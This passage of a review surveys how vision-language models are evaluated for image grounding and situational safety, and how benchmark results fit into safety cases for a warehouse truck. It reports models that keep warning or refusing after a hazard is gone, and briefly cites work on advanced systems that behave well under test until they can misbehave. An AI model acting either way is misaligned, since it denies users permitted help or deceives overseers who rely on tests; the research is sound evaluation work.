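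The study proposes two mechanisms for mirages. The model either answers from the text alone or forms a false image internally and answers from that. The main evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the mirage-like replies in that set were to questions a person could not answer without the image, compared with 58% and 50% in the other two sets. The question text also lowered Ovis's confidence in the correct answer on VQA-RAD but raised it on the other two sets.

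This fits the idea that the model had to invent an image for VQA-RAD, but nobody observed such an image inside it. The researchers trained separate probes on questions that seemed to need the image and questions that did not. The probes should have improved if this split separated the two mechanisms, but they did not. The researchers offer the distinction as a hypothesis.

The label is a more basic problem, because it is a judgement about behaviour. A model might use the photograph of the woman and still explain her running in nearly the same words as it would without the photograph. The procedure would label that reply mirage-like. A model that reports when an image is missing but ignores the images it does receive would get the opposite label. The probe inherits these mistakes. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, a probe that detected real mirages perfectly would score 80%, and one that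 had learnt the labelling mistakes could score higher. The researchers also tried two other labelling schemes and kept the one on which the probes did best, which is not necessarily the most accurate.

### Information that is present but unused

Even with better labels, a probe might detect information that did not affect the model's answer. For example, it might read "17" from the model's activations even though the model answered "17" because the bus was green.

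*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the altered pictures by Vo and colleagues. It examined cases where two Qwen models gave the familiar count instead of the true one. In 49.8% of these cases for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger, a probe partway through the model gave the true count a probability above 50%. In those cases, the model had encoded the extra leg or stripe, at least in a form that a probe could read, even though it answered wrongly.

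To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. One method blocks attention between chosen tokens so that information cannot pass from the image to the text. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that blocking a pathway shows how much worse the model does without it, but not whether the model normally uses it. Another method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. For example, the tester runs the model on a photograph of bus 17 and on an edited copy that reads 71, then puts some activations from the second run into the first. If the answer changes to 71, those activations affect the answer.

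Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used patching to study ten older open models and pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Probes could read the colour about equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". For nine of the models, the researchers then copied in activations from a picture of an ordinary yellow banana, using 100 pairs of pictures per model:

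| Activations replaced | Answers that changed to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 60–84% |
| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |

The first row is the least informative. Later layers work from the activations they receive, so replacing all of those activations is nearly the same as showing the model the yellow banana. The other two rows show that, at the chosen layer, the colour information that determined the answer was still mostly in the image tokens.

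Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that these models represent images well but make errors when weighing visual information against prior expectations. The probes support the first claim, but the patching experiments don't establish the second. The researchers mostly used patching to turn correct answers into wrong ones and never tried to turn "yellow" into "blue". When they pushed activations towards the unusual colour in three of the models, accuracy rose by at most 3.8 points.

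Xu and colleagues ran a more careful version on newer models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. They swapped image-token activations between two pictures that differed only in the feature that determined the answer. As a control, they swapped in activations from an unrelated picture with the same answer as the original. In early and middle layers, the matched swap moved the model towards the other answer more often than the control did. By the last layer they tested, this difference was no longer consistent, though probes could still detect some of the features. A successful probe at that layer is therefore poor evidence that the activations it uses still affect the answer. The study counted how often the scores moved but didn't measure how far, and it used only pairs that the model had answered correctly.

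Patching can also miss information that a model uses. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model had to tell a left square from a right one. Swapping only the tokens that covered the squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping them together with the tokens for the surrounding background did. Some of the information about position was in tokens that covered no object. A tester who replaced only the tokens over the bus's digits could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had not read the digits.

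### Whether certification needs internal evidence

The case for requiring internal evidence starts from Block's argument that two systems can behave alike even if only one is intelligent. Testers may never think of the test that would distinguish a model that reads digits from one that relies on green paint. Asadi and colleagues also warn that a model may use images in one field and ignore them in another, and that neither measuring its accuracy nor reading its reasoning would reveal this.

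The opposing view is that internal evidence only supplements behavioural evidence. The label in *Mirage Probes* came from comparing replies, and patching counts as a success only if it changes the model's answer. Activations can be interpreted only by relating them to behaviour. Asadi and colleagues themselves suggest a behavioural check: testing whether a model's replies change when the image is removed.

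For grounding, the second view seems right. Editing the digits in the photograph tests the same dependence as patching, with less risk of disturbing the model in unnatural ways. Internal evidence could contribute more to claims about generalisation. If engineers knew how a model reads bus numbers and could confirm that it works the same way at night, they would have a reason to trust it on photographs they had not tested. None of these studies explains a model's behaviour that fully, so for now their methods are more useful for finding weaknesses. For example, if activations from the green paint changed the number a model gave, the tester would know to try a photograph of a red number 17.

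Anyone who accepts Block's argument needs internal evidence to establish human understanding, but that evidence cannot settle the matter until they specify which internal processes would count as understanding.

Probing and patching also require access to a model's activations. These studies used open models, whose activations anyone can record. A fire service that buys a closed model can test it on edited photographs itself, but would need the developer's help to examine its activations.

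## Tests of situational understanding and evidence from use

Someone opens a microwave, photographs the bowl of soup inside and asks a vision-language model, "How long should I heat this?" A metal knife is lying beside the bowl. To respond well, the model has to do four things:

- notice the knife;
- interpret the scene, in which a metal object is inside an oven that the user is about to switch on;
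- anticipate that the knife may cause sparks or a fire;
- judge what to do, which is to tell the user to take the knife out before heating the soup.

Together these make up situational understanding, a grasp of what is happening in a scene, what may follow and how to act on it. A model that notices the knife may still answer "two minutes". A warning doesn't prove that the model did all four things, because a model that warned about metal in every photograph of a microwave would also get this one right.

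### Which part fails

*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MSSBench, an early benchmark of this kind, with 1,960 pairs of an image and a request. The image makes the request safe in half of the pairs and dangerous in the other half. In the chat part, a user might ask how to practise running, with an image of either a clear path or the edge of a cliff. In the household part, the model plans actions for a robot, and one instruction is to turn on a microwave with a knife in it.

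The models of 2024 nearly always complied with requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, responded correctly to 94.8% of the safe chat requests but only 43.5% of the dangerous ones. On household tasks, the figures were 98.4% and 13.4%. Its overall average was 64.0%, only 14 points above what a model would score by always complying. Asking models directly whether the user's intention was safe raised their average scores but also produced more false alarms.

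To find out why models did so badly on the household tasks, Zhou and colleagues split the work into two steps. In the first, the model named the thing in the scene that mattered most for safety. In the second, it judged the instruction with that in mind. They then replaced the first step with correct information:

| What the second step received | Claude | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choice of what to check | 62.1% | 69.0% |
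| The right thing to check | 76.3% | 82.2% |
| What is actually there | 83.6% | 87.1% |

Most of the gain came from telling the models what to check, before telling them what was there. They could often detect the knife in the microwave but did not single it out. However, the supplied text also provided part of the interpretation, because mentioning only the knife implies that it matters.

Giving the model a correct description of the gesture hardly helped in *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026), a benchmark in which the same hand gesture calls for different responses in different places. A raised palm, for example, may be a greeting in a living room, but beside a crane it may be an order to stop. The benchmark combined 600 photographs of six gestures with eight written scenarios. The model had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses: stop at once, slow down or watch more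 closely, get help, carry on, or check with a person. In a further test, it received the gesture's name and shape in words instead of a photograph.

| Model | Gesture correct | Response correct | Response correct, gesture given as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.4% | 53.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.9% | 39.5% | 41.7% |
| InternVL2-8B | 64.2% | 46.8% | 50.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 50.5% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
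| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 45.8% | 32.9% | 33.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models fail because they misjudge what a gesture calls for, and LLaVA-NeXT is their most persuasive example. It recognised fewer than half of the gestures, yet giving it the correct names raised its score by only 0.4 points. It chose "stop at once" for 62% of all items, so the gesture made little difference to its response. Four of the five models almost never chose to check with a person, although that was the right response to a quarter of the items.

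It is still unclear how poor the models' judgement is. The answer key contains only 48 decisions, one for each of six gestures in each of eight scenarios. The researchers settled these among themselves and had no one else take the test. Some of the decisions are debatable. For example, the "call me" sign (thumb and little finger extended) counts as a request for help when the person making it is alone beside a hospital bed or in a care home. GPT-4o classed about half of these cases as harmless, and some people might agree with it.

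Kim and colleagues also point out that a table listing the most common correct response to each gesture would score 62.5% (30 of 48 decisions), more than any model. But building that table requires the answer key, and its lead over GPT-4o, which got 27 decisions right when given the gesture in words, is too small to matter.

The two benchmarks probably give different results because the important detail is harder to notice in one than in the other. In *SafeGesture*, the prompt asks about the hand, so the model does not have to work out that the hand matters. In a kitchen, the danger may be one object among thirty. Better perception will therefore help much more in some uses than in others. A developer can find out how much it helps in the intended use by making the same substitution on examples from that use.

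Interpreting and anticipating are harder to test when everything important is in plain view. For *EgoSafe*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) staged 250 short scenes and filmed them with a phone from the point of view of someone involved. In one, a thief drops a water bottle and bends over the victim's open bag while apologising. An accomplice's hand reaches in from the other side, and afterwards the wallet is gone. The questions cover, in order, what was there at the start, what the camera could not see, what happened out of sight, and what kind of event it was. Qwen3-VL described the bag and the wallet correctly but answered that nobody had stolen anything.

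GPT-5 scored 74.60 on reasoning, the best open model 52.92, and people 89.93. The gap between GPT-5 and people is hard to interpret because the 15 volunteers chose from a list of options, whereas the models wrote their own answers. GPT-5 then graded those answers, including its own. The pattern across the four questions is more useful. GPT-5 scored close to people on the first and last questions but trailed them on the middle two. A model can evidently recognise a theft without having worked out how it happened, and a test with only the last question would not show this.

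### Removing the hazard

If the user takes the knife out and sends a new photograph, the model should give a heating time. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tested this kind of change with 1,181 scenarios and 2,452 altered versions. Most alterations changed the request, some writing in the image or a single object. A model passed an unsafe-to-safe pair only if it warned or refused when the hazard was present and helped when it was gone, so a model that always refused or always helped could not pass. The eleven models passed between 30.4% and 58.4% of these pairs.

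Li and Liu also separated the two ways of failing:

| Model | Treated the original as unsafe | Then helped once the hazard was gone | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 74.9% | 58.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 37.0% | 96.4% | 35.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 96.6% | 30.4% |

The second column counts only the cases that the model had treated as unsafe. Claude caught far more hazards than the other two models, but in a quarter of those cases it kept warning or refusing after the hazard had gone. Doubao and LLaVA-OneVision failed mainly because they missed the hazard. A fire service, which has to deal with missed fires, could reasonably prefer a different model from someone choosing a household assistant, who has to put up with needless warnings.

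When Li and Liu asked the models to report their evidence in a fixed format, the reports scored about 71 out of 100 for identifying the relevant words and visual details. They scored only 43.6 for explaining how the image and the request combined to create a risk, and 51.1 for the right way to respond. This fits the idea that noticing is the easier part. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the reference evidence and also graded the reports, without receiving the images. Human reviewers agreed with 84.3% of its evidence grades in a sample, but they did not check whether the reference evidence was right.

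### Labels that one input gives away

All of these tests are meant to require both the image and the request. To check whether five public benchmarks do, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict their "safe" and "unsafe" labels from the image or the request alone in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*.

The audit measures success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a classifier that gives every case a danger score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the score threshold that separates "safe" from "unsafe".

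Zhang and colleagues began with a simple classifier that received only basic statistics about the colours in different parts of each image:

| Benchmark | AUROC from colours alone |
|---|---|
| MMSafeAware | 1.00 |
| VLGuard | 0.99 |
| MOSSBench (one part, 76 items) | 0.89 |
| VSCBench | 0.59 |
| MSSBench | 0.59 |

Colours were not much use on the last two, so the researchers trained probes on the visual tokens inside two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. The image came before the request in the prompt, so these tokens could not contain any information about the request. The probes still achieved an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 on photographs they had not been trained on. In MSSBench, every photograph appears with more than one request but always has the same label.

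Some of these results are more damaging than others. If a benchmark's labels follow perfectly from colours, its safe and unsafe images must have been collected in different ways, and a high score on it may have nothing to do with safety. A probe that picks out cliff edges may be detecting real hazards, but a benchmark it can solve doesn't show whether a model takes the request into account or treats the photograph as dangerous whatever the user wants.

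One remedy is to use the same photograph with both a harmless and a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues made 198 such pairs from MOSSBench. A probe that has only the photograph must then score exactly 0.5, because the photograph is the same in both cases. But a probe can still predict the label from the request. When the researchers replaced every photograph with a plain grey image, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B reached an AUROC of 0.9645, meaning that it ranked the harmful request higher in about 96 of 100 comparisons. With the photographs, the corresponding score was 0.9390. Removing pairs that contained any of 80 hazard-related words did not help, so the harmful and harmless requests must have differed in their phrasing as a whole.

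The researchers then crossed two scenes with two requests, using material from MSSBench. In the kitchen example, the four cases would be:

| | "What is in this picture?" | "How long should I heat this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave without a knife | Safe | Safe |
| Microwave with a knife | Safe | Unsafe |

The classifier has to give the unsafe case the highest score of the four. A rule that uses only the photograph gives both cases in the bottom row the same score, so at best it picks between them at random. A rule that uses only the request likewise gives the two cases in the right-hand column the same score. Neither rule can therefore rank the unsafe case first more than half of the time, a score of 0.500.

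AUROC would be a poor choice of measure here. The photograph-only rule ranks the unsafe case above the two cases without a knife and ties with the third, which gives

(1 + 1 + ½) / 3 = 5/6 ≈ 0.833.

A rule that ignored the request would then still get a respectable AUROC, so Zhang and colleagues relied on the ranking within each group of four. On 600 groups, probes on the final prompt token, which has access to both inputs, ranked the unsafe case first 95.8% of the time for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for SmolVLM2. These models clearly contained information about both the scene and the request.

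But a model can pass without working out how the photograph and the request fit together. The researchers also ran each model on the photograph alone and the request alone, then trained a linear probe on the two sets of activations side by side. The probe reached 93.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 85.9% for SmolVLM2. Such a probe in effect adds a score for "this scene is dangerous" to a score for "the user wants to do something", and the unsafe case has the highest total. The same rule would also flag the photograph of the knife in the microwave if the user asked how to close the kitchen curtains. Adding a third request, for an action that the hazard does not affect, would expose a model that relies on this rule.

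Another audit, *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026), found an even simpler shortcut. Labelling a case unsafe if its image's longest side was over 640 pixels, and safe otherwise, gave the correct label for 82.3% of MSSBench's chat cases. The sizes probably differed because Zhou and colleagues had taken the safe photographs from an existing collection and most of the unsafe ones from a web search. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 beat this rule, with 88.4%.

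Barrios and Barrios also made a smaller version of the test, with 88 pairs, on which the size rule does no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on it and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8%, so both must have relied on something other than image size. The result is also a sign of progress since 2024, although answering "safe" or "unsafe" is easier than volunteering a warning.

### Ranking a danger and acting on it

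Barrios and Barrios show how large that difference can be with the example of a user who asks for the best camera settings for moving trains. In one photograph the user is looking down on a rail yard, and in the other standing on the track. When the prompt asked for a safety verdict, the small model LFM2.5-VL-3B gave "unsafe" a probability of 1.8% for the yard and 70.4% for the track. When the prompt contained only the user's question, the model recommended a fast shutter speed and did not mention the track.

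Qwen3.5-2B also ranked the two scenes correctly, at 8.5% and 26.9%. Both figures are below 50%, so it called both scenes safe. To find out how often this happens, the researchers compared *R*, the share of pairs in which a model gives the dangerous scene the higher score, with *A*, the accuracy of its verdicts. They split the difference into three parts:

*R* − *A* = (*A*\* − *A*) + (AUROC − *A*\*) + (*R* − AUROC),

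where *A*\* is the best accuracy that any single cut-off could achieve. The first part is what a better cut-off would recover. The second comes from overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe scenes, which no cut-off can fix. The third reflects comparisons that work only within a pair, as when a model ranks the two railway scenes correctly but gives a harmless kitchen a higher score than either.

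On MSSBench's chat cases, 12 of 14 small open models were better at ranking cases by danger than at labelling them safe or dangerous. The three parts of the gap had median sizes of 4.1, 5.5 and 3.4 points. Adjusting the cut-off would therefore help, but for most models it would leave more than half of the gap. It would also not change the models' answers to ordinary questions, which are what matter to a user in danger. Three other models judged the answers of the two best rankers without being told which scene each came from, and found that the answers barely differed between safe and dangerous scenes.

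### Blind and low-vision users

People who are blind or have low vision already use vision-language models to read labels, check food and identify medicines. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 of them an app for two weeks. The app used GPT-4o to describe each photograph and answer follow-up questions. The participants made 551 diary entries and asked 626 questions.

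The descriptions were very accurate, averaging 2.9 on a three-point scale. But the model answered 22.2% of questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%, so about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. The error rate was higher for questions about text and graphics, at 34.6%. The mistakes included wrong addresses, wrong cooking times and a medicine dose given as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

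The researchers identified these errors by reviewing the recorded photographs and conversations. The participants, who had to rely on the answers at the time, gave the app an average of 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 4.13 for satisfaction. Someone who cannot read the bottle has little reason to doubt a wrong dose, because it sounds just like a right one. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of how vision-language models describe products, reports an earlier experiment in which blind and low-vision people used a prototype object recogniser to identify common foods such as crisps and canned goods. They caught only half of its errors, even after several attempts. If the users of the GPT-4o app did equally well, about one answer in nine would have been wrong without anyone noticing, but this is only a rough guess because the two tasks are quite different.

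The participants were all experienced users of such apps, so beginners might fare differently. They also knew that researchers would look at their photographs, and the model is old. The high trust ratings may still matter with newer models, because people check less when an assistant is usually right.

### When the photograph never arrives

A user who cannot see the photograph also cannot tell whether the model received it. Suppose an app uploads each photograph to a server and puts a link to it in the request. If the upload fails and the app sends the request anyway, the model will often produce a mirage, answering as if it had seen the photograph. The app receives a fluent reply and a success code, so it logs no error.

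The app can refuse to send a request without an image. It can also check how many tokens the model processed, since a photograph adds many. Neither check catches a request that links to the previous photograph, which leads the model to answer accurately about the wrong image. To prevent that, the app has to confirm that the model received the photograph the camera just took.

Poor images are a more common problem than missing ones, particularly when the camera moves. Chen and colleagues made 11 altered copies of each of their videos, including blurred, shaken and darkened ones, and the reasoning scores of five open models fell by 24% to 44% on average. But InternVL 3.5's score also fell from 68 to 53 on videos that were only mirrored, which removes hardly any evidence. They generated new questions for each copy, so some of the drop may come from harder questions. Using the same questions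 for both versions would avoid this problem.

Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bossen and colleagues that tested whether models could recognise the gestures pedestrians make to cars. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on F1, which penalises both missed gestures and false reports and has a maximum of 1. Experts scored 0.70. The experiment used recorded gestures rather than live driving, and the medical results by Asadi and colleagues likewise come from benchmarks and simulated failures. These results show what could go wrong in a car or a clinic, but not how often it does or whether a driver or doctor would catch it.

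### Whether a benchmark score predicts use

The diary study records what people actually photograph and ask, how often they follow up (in 68% of entries), and what is at stake when the answer is wrong. A benchmark can't supply this information because its designers decide these things themselves. Li and Liu say that their scenarios do not estimate how common each risk is in the real world.

Field evidence also has gaps. There is no answer key, so someone has to work out the right answer from the photograph afterwards, which may be impossible if the label is out of focus. Twenty people are unlikely to encounter a fire or a gas leak in two weeks, so their experience puts no useful limit on how often a model would miss one. Users also don't send the model a second photograph of the same bottle with a different dose on the label, so a correct answer in the field does not show that the model read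 the label.

None of these studies checked whether models with higher benchmark scores make fewer mistakes in use. That would require several models with known scores, each used by similar people for similar tasks. The closest evidence is indirect. Benchmark studies had found that GPT-4o's image descriptions often approached the quality of human ones, and its descriptions in the diary study were accurate. But it got more than a fifth of the follow-up questions wrong, so describing photographs well did not guarantee correct answers to the more specific questions people went on to ask.

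According to a study that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite, two earlier reading apps read every word on printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Performance can also drop between benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect unsafe cases on either VSCBench or MSSBench and applied it to the other, its AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. That result concerns probes rather than the models' own answers, but a buyer who has only a benchmark score will probably need to test the model on the actual task.

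## Question-answering results in a safety case

Suppose driverless trucks carry pallets through a warehouse and over a pedestrian crossing. Every half second, a camera above the crossing sends an image to a vision-language model, which is asked, "Is anyone in the truck's path or about to enter it?" If the model answers "yes", the truck stops. The supplier points out that the model passed a well-known visual question-answering test, and the warehouse operator has to decide how much weight to give that result.

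### How a safety case is built

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for a safety case to contain a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. For the crossing, the top claim might be that the risk of a truck hitting someone stays below a limit the company has set, provided the lights are on and trucks travel at no more than 2 metres per second. These conditions are the scope of the case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists scope as one of the four components of a safety case, along with objectives, arguments and evidence.

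The top claim is too broad to test directly, so the company splits it into sub-claims:

- The model receives a current image of the whole crossing.
- When someone is at risk, the model answers "yes".
- The answer comes early enough for the truck to stop.
- If no image or no answer arrives, the truck stops anyway.

The company has to explain why the top claim follows from these four sub-claims. The argument also assumes, for example, that nobody moves the camera and that the floor is dry enough for the brakes to work. A defeater is a statement that, if true, invalidates a step in the argument or undermines its evidence. "A stack of pallets can hide a person from the camera" is a defeater for the second sub-claim. The company must either show that this statement is false or change the system.

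The sub-claim about the model must still be quantified. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a method for doing this. Engineers first work out how the model could contribute to an accident, then translate this into measurable requirements. These include performance requirements, such as detecting a person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and robustness requirements, such as doing so in all expected lighting and whatever the person's posture. Hawkins and colleagues warn against generic measures because mistakes differ in their consequences. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than misreading it as 70.

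Someone first has to define "at risk" for the crossing. Suppose the model's answer can take 1.5 seconds to reach the truck, and the truck then needs one more second and one metre to stop. The truck will travel four metres in those 2.5 seconds, while a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 3.5 metres. So the model must answer "yes" for people walking towards the truck's path who are still 3.5 metres from it. A benchmark gives a correct answer the same mark however long it takes. Hawkins and colleagues point out that timing requirements call for tests of the whole system, including its hardware.

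Parts that work well alone can also fail together. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about AI systems that might cause catastrophes, but its procedure of assessing each part of a system by itself and then looking for dangerous interactions is useful here too. For example, one truck might stop correctly for a pedestrian and then hide that pedestrian from the camera as a second truck approaches.

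### "It passed the visual test, so it understands the scene"

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, observe that common safety practices, including tests of a model's capabilities, rely on arguments that nobody has written down. The supplier's argument, written out, is:

1. The model answered 98% of a benchmark's questions about people and vehicles correctly.
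2. A model could not do that without understanding such scenes.
3. Therefore the model understands what is happening at the crossing.
4. Therefore it will stop the truck whenever someone is at risk.

The first step is a measurement and may well be true. The others depend on the word "understanding", whose meaning changes between steps. In the second step, it means whatever it takes to answer the benchmark's questions, but by the fourth it includes recognising every danger at a particular crossing in time to act. The company can look for defeaters at each step, and at least five deserve an answer.

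One concern is that the model relies on a shortcut. Many photographs of people near forklifts show them in high-visibility vests, so a model might treat the vest as the sign of danger and ignore a visitor in a dark coat. Matched images from the crossing would test for this. In some pairs, the same person stands in the truck's path and then behind a barrier, so the correct answer changes. In others, only the clothing changes, so the answer should stay the same. Staff who know the site should help choose what to vary, because testers who have never worked there may overlook some shortcuts.

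The model may also have trained on the benchmark. Testing it on new images from the site, which the supplier has never had, would avoid this problem. Hawkins and colleagues require people independent of the model's developers to carry out the final check on a separate data set. They also want a record of how the testers prevented leaks. The testers should put each day's video entirely in either the development set or the final test set, because a random split could put almost identical frames, half a second apart, in both.

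Changed conditions are a defeater even when the test was fair and the model passed it for the right reasons. The night shift may work under different lamps, steam may drift in from a cold store, and seasonal stock may block half the view. The company needs test images from each condition and from the likely combinations. As an example of unrepresentative data, Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from men. They also recommend checking the assumptions during use. In their example, a self-driving car measures the light and hands control to the driver when it becomes too dark. A warehouse truck could slow to a crawl instead.

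The company needs a different kind of test for lost images, since accuracy on real images cannot show what the system does without them. Models often answer confidently about an image that never arrived. Testers should have a truck approach a dummy while they unplug the camera, cover the lens or send pictures from another camera, each in separate runs, and count how often the truck keeps moving. They should also freeze the picture on an empty crossing to confirm that the system checks each image's time stamp against the clock and stops the truck when the image is old.

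Finally, the model may behave differently in use than it did under test. The benchmark may have used larger images, a different prompt or a longer time limit, or the supplier may have updated the model since. Clymer and colleagues also consider advanced systems that deliberately behave well until they have a good opportunity to misbehave. The company can gather evidence on both problems through shadow deployment, in which it runs the exact version it plans to use on live images while another system controls the trucks. People can then review the footage, and the company can compare the miss rate with the one from staged tests. If the model might recognise a test, the staged incidents also have to look like ordinary work.

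A company cannot investigate every possible defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a way for developers to decide which to investigate first. It reports that quantifying confidence in a safety case is difficult, though trying can improve the case. At the crossing, lost images seem a good place to start, because the test is easy to run and a frozen camera could endanger everyone who crosses until somebody notices.

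It also helps if someone other than the developer looks for the defeaters. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), proposals for AI safety cases explicitly cite the use of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Those industries have also had failures, including the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Clymer and colleagues cite Charles Haddon-Cave's review of that crash, which proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that assessors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues would keep the safety case but have independent experts write a risk case against it, as in a trial.

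### What a clean run of 1,000 trials shows

Suppose the company stages 1,000 incidents at the crossing and the model catches every one. By Shieber's calculation, a model that misses people with probability *p* has a clean run of 1,000 independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^1000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.003. A higher miss rate would make a clean run less likely than 5%, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test does not show that. For large numbers of trials, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

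| Trials without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Misses this allows in 10,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1 |

If someone is at risk at the crossing 40 times a day, that adds up to 10,000 occasions in 250 working days. A perfect result on 1,000 trials is therefore compatible with missing about 30 people a year, which would be intolerable if nothing else protected them.

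A second safeguard can greatly reduce the number of misses. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) includes a template for systems in which a safety monitor accompanies a machine-learning component. If each truck had a laser scanner that caught 99% of the people the model missed, the 30 misses would fall to 0.3 a year. But this figure needs evidence that the scanner works when the model fails. If steam hides people from both, multiplying the two failure rates gives far too low an estimate.

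Benchmark results rarely justify even the 0.3% bound, partly because overall scores combine different kinds of error. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 test images show someone at risk. A model that always answered "no" would score 95%. Even a perfect score would include only 50 trials of recognising someone at risk, so the upper bound on the miss rate would be 5.8%.

The questions are often not independent either. If testers film 40 people crossing and take 25 images from each film, they have 1,000 images, but a model that fails to detect someone in a dark coat in one image may fail in all 25. If the model's result is the same for every image of a given person, the test contains only 40 independent trials, and the bound rises to 7.2%. Benchmarks with several questions about each photograph have the same problem.

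Dependence between mistakes also makes majority voting, a common way of compensating for them, less effective. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is right 80% of the time on single images and takes the majority verdict over several. With five images, the majority would be right 94% of the time if mistakes were unrelated, but still only 80% if they always persisted from one image to the next.

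The trials must also be representative of conditions at the crossing. Benchmark makers choose questions for their difficulty or variety, or because the photographs were available. Nobody knows what share of the questions resembles a given warehouse at 5 a.m., so the score cannot be converted into a miss rate there.

Reporting only the best of several results can also understate the miss rate. Suppose a developer tests 20 prompts on 1,000 trials each, and every prompt has a true miss rate of 0.3%. Each prompt has a 5% chance of producing no misses. If the prompts' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one produces no misses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The developer can still choose the best prompt this way, but then needs 1,000 new trials to measure its miss rate.

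Doubts like these can easily outweigh the statistical uncertainty. Suppose the company is 90% sure that its trials were representative, and that the miss rate is 0.3% if they were and 5% if they weren't. The overall probability of a miss is then

0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0077,

or about 77 in 10,000. Most of that comes from the 10% chance that the test was unsuitable. Running more trials of the same kind would barely change it.

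### What the standards ask for

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles. Its current edition, from March 2023, requires developers to argue that the risk is acceptable even though sensor data may be misleading and test or training data may be biased (UL, 2023). Developers may exclude difficult conditions from the scope, but they must then show that the exclusion is safe. For example, if a vehicle is not meant to drive in snow, the safety case must still cover snow that nobody forecast.

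UL 4600 sets no pass mark for perception. According to Underwriters Laboratories, its first edition set no performance criteria and no acceptable level of risk. The standard requires an independent assessor, mainly to check that the safety case is complete and traceable, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the assessor may work for the company being assessed. ULSE, which maintains the standard, gives examples of what a case should address, such as what happens if mud covers a sensor. It also mentions a proposed US law, the BUILD America 250 Act, which would require makers of automated trucks to show in a safety case that their trucks are at least as safe as conventional ones.

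*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera and its software can work exactly as designed and still fail to detect a pedestrian. The standard treats evaluating known scenarios and evaluating unknown ones as separate tasks, so a good result on foreseen dangers covers only part of the evaluation. The 2022 edition is still the published one, but ISO is revising it and began studying a working draft in July 2026.

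ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) deals specifically with AI. Its introduction explains that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk. ISO therefore concentrates on how to build an argument for each project, using both quantitative targets and qualitative reasoning, and on re-evaluating that argument while the vehicle is in use. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, a planned standard whose second part covers general requirements, entered the work programme on 7 October 2026. Work on ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* began in June.

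The two published ISO documents apply to road vehicles, so neither directly covers a warehouse truck. ISO has begun to extend the approach of ISO 21448 beyond roads with a committee draft, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*. The company can use the same principles in the meantime. Under them, the supplier's score adds little to a safety argument, because the argument has to concern one system in one place and a public benchmark result is the same for every customer.

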